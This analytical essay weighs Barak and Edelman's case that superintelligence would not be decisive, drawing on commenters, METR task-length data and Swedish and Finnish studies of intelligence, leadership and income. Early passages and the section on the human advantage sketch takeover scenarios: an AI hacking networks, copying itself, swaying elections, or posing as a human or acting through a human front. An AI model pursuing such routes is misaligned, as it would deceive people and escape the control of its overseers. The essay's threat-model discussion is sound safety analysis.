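Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI might develop. Barak and Edelman go through them to see which would put a machine in charge. Hacking, technology research and economic productivity are the work of engineers, scientists and middle managers, so an AI could excel at all three and still work for somebody else. Intelligence amplification, the ability to improve AI systems, would not make a system infinitely powerful. If most progress comes from using more computing power, an AI would have to acquire more hardware to keep improving. They apply Claim 1 to strategising, the ability to plan for distant goals. They answer social manipulation more briefly, by saying that superior intelligence is little help to a person trying to talk a dog out of a bone.

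An AI that is strong in hacking or engineering might not need any gift for long-term strategy. One commenter, imagining Yudkowsky's reply, suggested that an AI with no advantage in complicated plans would choose a simple one. It would break into computer networks, spread copies of itself, design microscopic machines and find people willing to build them. The bottlenecks that Kelly describes would apply to the machines but not to the hacking.

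Barak answered that attackers and defenders would both have AI tools and would search for the same flaws, one side to exploit them and the other to fix them, and that a flaw is easy to verify once found. Kosoy replied that defenders may struggle to specify what they want their tools to do. A proof that a program is secure doesn't help if the attacker exploits a hardware fault that the proof didn't cover. Since an attack on a network can succeed within hours, the difficulty of long-range forecasting offers little protection. Safety depends almost entirely on step 3, and on defenders having good enough tools and using them in time.

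A reader of the original blog post argued that an AI needs only one strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every possible strategy. They claim only that their conclusions are more likely true than false. They could also answer that the AI has to recognise the right strategy before trying it, which is difficult if the strategy's results are unpredictable, and that a failed attempt would alert everyone else.

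The dog example also drew the good reply that a person is better than another dog at getting the bone, because a person can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more. AI Impacts gives a more serious reason to doubt that AI could manipulate people at will. Some brain activity appears to be chaotic, and where it is, even a perfect copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second. If so, an AI could not rehearse a conversation on a simulated person and count on the real one to respond the same way.

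Mass persuasion, however, depends only on average effects. If one message wins over 5 per cent of its readers and another wins over 6 per cent, the second gains 10,000 more supporters for every million readers, although nobody can predict who they will be. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, an AI might swing a close election, because voters can often switch candidates without much harm to their own interests.

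### What the human half adds

Step 3 works only if humans with AI can keep up with AI alone, and chess gives some reason to doubt that they can. In a footnote, Barak and Edelman say that teams of humans and chess engines consistently beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and Barak and Edelman presume that the humans would now be superfluous.

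Barak and Edelman can fairly reply that chess is a short-term task, and that they expect machines to win at such tasks. In a company or a government, humans would contribute the long-range decisions, where a machine's lead should be small. But even a small lead may make the human unnecessary there too, and waiting for human approval takes time.

Humans may also have an advantage because other people trust them. One commenter argued that humans with AI advisers would beat an AI of about equal capability because they would seem less dangerous and find allies more easily. Barak thinks people would not accept an AI in place of human leaders unless it was better by a huge margin. Kosoy countered that an AI could pose as a human, or work through a human front who gained money and status in return.

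### Long tasks and judgement in 2026

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled humans. On METR's original chart, this length doubled every four months, or grew eightfold in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR updated the chart in November 2026 with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent but found that the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

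These results are compatible with Barak and Edelman's essay. Even a long programming task is short-term work in their sense if its answer can be checked, and they expected AI to become good at such work. But the results suggest that the difficulty of training AI for long tasks, their Claim 4, is less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2022.

METR also tested work that is harder to score. Newsroom America reports that in one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor was not surprised that they struggled with open-ended tasks, and Barak and Edelman had expected AI to do best where people can grade the results. But neither task involves forecasting a chaotic system, so these failures may reflect how developers train models today. Better training could correct that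 but could not remove a limit set by chaos.

Ramez Naam doubts that even the results on checkable tasks carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the estimated task length is 33 times that in OpenAI's data and 41 times that in Google's. If task length doubles every four months, a constant 33-fold gap would put AI use at OpenAI about 20 months behind the estimates, but Naam finds that the gap is growing.

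Running Barak and Edelman's thought experiment would be a more direct test. Researchers could compare pairs of similar firms, one led by an AI and the other by a human with AI engineers and advisers. If the AI-led firm did better in 55 per cent of pairs, researchers would need nearly 800 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, and each comparison would have to run for years.

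## Evidence from human ability, jobs and income

Nobody has yet compared firms led by AI with firms led by people, but researchers have measured how closely human leaders' intelligence correlates with their success. Much of the evidence comes from Sweden, where for decades the army tested the intelligence of nearly every man at 18 or 19 and government registers recorded what he later did and earned. Barak and Edelman use these records to support their view that intelligence matters less for long-range decisions.

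### Chief executives and doctors

They take their figures from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017) by Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, a study of men born between 1951 and 1980. The army scored each man's reasoning from 1 to 9. Those who scored 5 or more also met a psychologist, who rated their leadership potential based on traits such as social maturity and emotional stability.

| Occupation | Reasoning, SD above average | Leadership score | Yearly earnings, thousand kronor |
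|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 6.1 | 676 |
| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more | 0.85 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic economists | 1.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 6.5 | 640 |

Heads of large firms earn three times as much as doctors but have lower reasoning scores. Barak and Edelman infer that running a company or a country takes less cognitive skill than medicine or law, whose decisions have shorter time horizons. They argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers, about 3 standard deviations above average.

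Differences among the leaders suggest the opposite. Heads of large firms score higher than heads of small ones, even though they make decisions for more people and presumably look further ahead. The same pattern appears in politics, where reasoning scores on the nine-point scale average 5.5 for unsuccessful council candidates, 5.9 for councillors, 6.2 for mayors and 6.4 for members of parliament. Family advantage explains only part of this, since Dal Bó and colleagues found that elected politicians also scored well above their own brothers. The high average among doctors may reflect medical school admission, which depends heavily on school grades, as much as what the work rewards.

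A larger study found a smaller gap between doctors and executives. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2015), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, followed 1.3 million Swedish men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. In companies with assets of at least 10 billion kronor (about 1.2 billion dollars), the chief executives averaged 7.2 for reasoning, against 7.5 for doctors and 7.1 for engineers. The median chief executive of such a company was in the top 17 per cent, still far from the top 0.1 per cent.

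The psychologists' rating also predicted who got the job better than reasoning did. In a formula that Adams and colleagues fitted to the data, the rating had a weight of 58 per cent, reasoning 31 per cent and height 12 per cent. An extra centimetre of height raised a man's chance of running a company about as much as 0.9 extra IQ points. For every large-company chief executive, there were more than a hundred managers who had a better combination of the three traits than the median large-company chief executive but never ran a large company in those seven years.

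Barak and Edelman think companies are unlikely to do better with smarter chief executives than they now hire, because companies pay so much for the job that they would surely have noticed if they did. But if success in the job is as hard to judge as Barak and Edelman say, boards would struggle to learn whether smarter chief executives do better. Companies also do not always look for the most able candidate. Heirs who ran family firms scored about 0.27 standard deviations lower in reasoning than the heads of non-family firms of similar size.

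### Why top earners can have modest scores

Direct evidence about the returns to intelligence comes from the average income of very able people, not the average ability of top earners. A hypothetical example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose that ability and income rank both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.35. Each extra standard deviation (SD) of ability then raises a person's expected income rank by 0.35 SD, however able the person already is, so returns do not diminish on this scale.

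| Ability | Typical income percentile | Chance of being in the top 1% of earners |
|---|---|---|
| average | 50th | 0.7% |
| 1 SD above | 64th | 1.7% |
| 2 SD above | 76th | 4.1% |
| 3 SD above | 85th | 8.7% |

With a correlation of 0.35 between ability and income, a person 3 SD above average in ability is 13 times as likely as an average person to reach the top 1 per cent of earners. Yet the average ability of those top earners is only 0.93 SD above the mean, which is 0.35 times their average income position of 2.67 SD above the mean. People of exceptional ability have much better odds, but they are so rare that people of moderate ability make up most of the group. A modest average among top earners is therefore not evidence of diminishing returns.

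The same reasoning undermines the expectation that leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent for ability. Suppose that running a large firm counts as a top-0.1-per-cent career, and that ability explains half of the variation in career success, with luck, personality, family and everything else explaining the other half. Even then, only about one in six of these leaders would be in the top 0.1 per cent for ability.

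However, their average would be about 2.4 SD above the mean, while heads of large Swedish firms actually average 0.85 SD above it. That would fit a correlation of only about 0.25. So Barak and Edelman have good evidence that reasoning ability plays a modest part in deciding who leads, but not that its benefits shrink as it increases or that a much smarter leader would do no better in the job.

### The Swedish plateau

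A true plateau would be harder to explain away. In the invented example, average ability keeps rising with income, from 0.61 SD in the top 10 per cent of earners to 0.93 in the top 1 per cent and 1.18 in the top 0.1 per cent. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, found that average ability in Sweden stops rising with income among top earners.

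One study compared men's army test scores with their wages over 11 years centred on the age of 40. Its sample was 59,387 of the 670,203 men who entered the workforce between 1991 and 2003 (washparkprophet, 2023, *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige ...*). Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about 60,000 euros a year, then levelled off at about 1 SD above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much as the next 2 per cent (Linköping University, 2023). This top group had only about 590 men, so chance could shift their average score by about 0.08 SD either way. That might explain the slight dip, but hardly the whole plateau.

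Keuschnigg and colleagues had expected something like this plateau because of family advantage and luck. oikofuge, in *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, explains the model by Denrell and Liu behind the idea. Simulated people go through a series of trials in which each success makes the next more likely. The most skilled succeed nearly every time, so early luck adds little to their results. Moderately skilled people are far more numerous, and early luck carries a few of them to the very top, where they outnumber the most skilled. Skill still helps everyone in this simulation. If the model describes Sweden, the plateau means that a very high income is a poor sign of very high ability, and doesn't imply that the benefits of ability have run out.

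Neighbouring Finland and Norway don't show the plateau. *Steeper at the Top* (2024), by Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö, covers over 350,000 men in each country and appeared in the same journal as the Swedish study. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top*, ability rose most steeply among the highest earners, and income rose most steeply among the ablest men. The top 1 per cent of earners scored on average 1 SD above median earners, close to the Swedish level. The main difference is that the top 1 per cent stand out in ability from the people just below them in Finland and Norway, but not in Sweden.

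This steep rise at the top isn't evidence of increasing returns, though. Terviö (2023) reported in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, an earlier note on Finland alone, that men at the 80th percentile of earnings were on average at the 60th percentile in the ability test. Men at the 90th percentile of earnings averaged the 68th, and those in the top 1 per cent averaged the 80th. The invented example gives the 60th, 65th and 80th when its correlation is raised to 0.42, which is almost the same steepening, even though its returns are constant. Percentiles near the top are more standard deviations apart than those in the middle, so a straight line bends upwards when plotted against them. The example fits the lower half of Finnish earners less well, because their average ability hardly varies with income. Terviö suspects that some able men are in the lower half only because they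 were ill or living abroad.

Nobody has explained why Sweden differs. Terviö offers several possibilities:

- The two datasets cover partly different birth years, and the Swedish test has four parts where the Finnish one has three. It is hard to see why this would matter only for the top tenth of earners.
- High earners may take some of their pay as capital income, which the wage data miss. But leaving out business income made little difference in Finland.
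- Sweden tested men before military service, including many who never served, while Finland tested them in their first weeks as soldiers. If future high earners in Sweden made less effort, their scores would be less reliable.
- The two economies may really reward ability differently, though Terviö could not think of a mechanism.

persistentruminator, in *IQ & Income*, suggests that high ability pays off only late in a career, and finds that the Swedish curve still rises among men 20 years into theirs. But the main results in all three countries rest on income at about the same age, so timing is unlikely to explain the difference. Keuschnigg and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

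*Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations*, a review, describes work by Lindqvist and colleagues on ability and earnings among Swedish men. Earnings rose most steeply with test scores among the lowest scorers, and at similar rates in all the other groups. This suggests diminishing returns at the bottom of the scale but not at the top, which is where the argument against decisive superintelligence depends on them.

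### Looking for a threshold

In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (2021), Brown, Wai and Chabris looked for a level beyond which more ability stops helping. They used four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain, the earliest begun in 1957. People with higher ability in youth tended to do better in most areas of work, education, health and social life. The researchers found no threshold, and a curve explained on average only 0.1 percentage points more of the differences in these outcomes than a straight line did.

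This is good evidence against the popular idea that intelligence stops mattering above an IQ of about 120. Suppose ability explains a quarter of the differences in some outcome, which is about the strongest relationship found. If the benefit stopped completely at 120, a curve would explain roughly 0.6 percentage points more of those differences than a straight line. But if it stopped only at the top 1 per cent, the improvement would be about 0.05 points, because so few people are above that level. A study of this kind could easily miss a flattening there.

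A long-running American study helps to fill that gap by following people who ranked in the top 1 per cent for mathematical ability at age 13, a group that ranges from about 2.3 standard deviations above average to more than 4. Stewart-Williams reports in *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, citing a review by Kimberley Ferriman Robertson and colleagues, that higher scores predicted greater achievement even within this group.

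Invention is a more relevant measure than salary, since new technology is one of the main ways a superintelligence might get ahead. Terviö cites a Finnish study by Philippe Aghion and colleagues that matched army test scores to patent filings. About 7 per cent of men with the highest score in spatial reasoning were inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of those below the median. The share rose all the way up the scale. Most of the highest scorers still invented nothing, so ability was far from sufficient, but these figures show no sign that extra ability stopped helping.

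### From human scores to AI

Income is an imperfect measure of achievement and a worse measure of power. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018), in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, found that pay in finance had surged without any improvement in workers' talent. They conclude that finance workers were capturing more "rents", meaning pay above what would be needed to attract them. Savings may be a better measure of power than salary, but they are less correlated with ability. Gladstone and Barrett (2023), in *Understanding the functional form of the relationship*, studied British people born in 1970 and found that ability at age ten had a correlation of 0.21 with household income at 46, but only 0.13 with savings.

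These figures reflect what able people want as well as what they can do. Academic economists in Sweden score higher than the heads of large firms but earn about a quarter as much, and many of them presumably chose research over money. An AI that sought power would not divert its efforts to other goals. However, the psychologists' ratings mattered more than reasoning in selecting chief executives. An AI with superb reasoning might lack the qualities that make people willing to follow a leader, though its makers might give it those qualities.

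The tests are too coarse to reveal much about exceptional minds. The top score on the Swedish scale, a 9, covers the highest 4 per cent of men, so a good engineer and someone as able as John von Neumann could both receive it. According to Adams and colleagues, 17 per cent of large-company chief executives got that score, more than four times the share in the population, but the score does not show how many of them were extraordinary.

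These scales measure rank among people, a deeper problem that a finer test would not solve. The Swedish army gave a 9 to the top 4 per cent, however far their ability exceeded everyone else's, and IQ tests work in much the same way. One SD therefore reflects how rare a score is rather than a fixed amount of intelligence, and a relationship that is straight in SDs might be curved on another scale. An AI that reasons better than every human has no rank among humans, so neither the straight lines in most of these studies nor the Swedish plateau can be extrapolated to it.

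The evidence covers only the human range of ability, which is as much a problem for people who expect superintelligence to be overwhelming as for those who doubt it. The data on Finnish inventors show that ability is valuable across that range, but they can't show how much more a mind beyond it would invent, or whether the need to wait for experiments would soon limit it too. Army test data can't show the effects of thinking a thousand times faster than other people or making a million copies of oneself, because nobody tested could do either.
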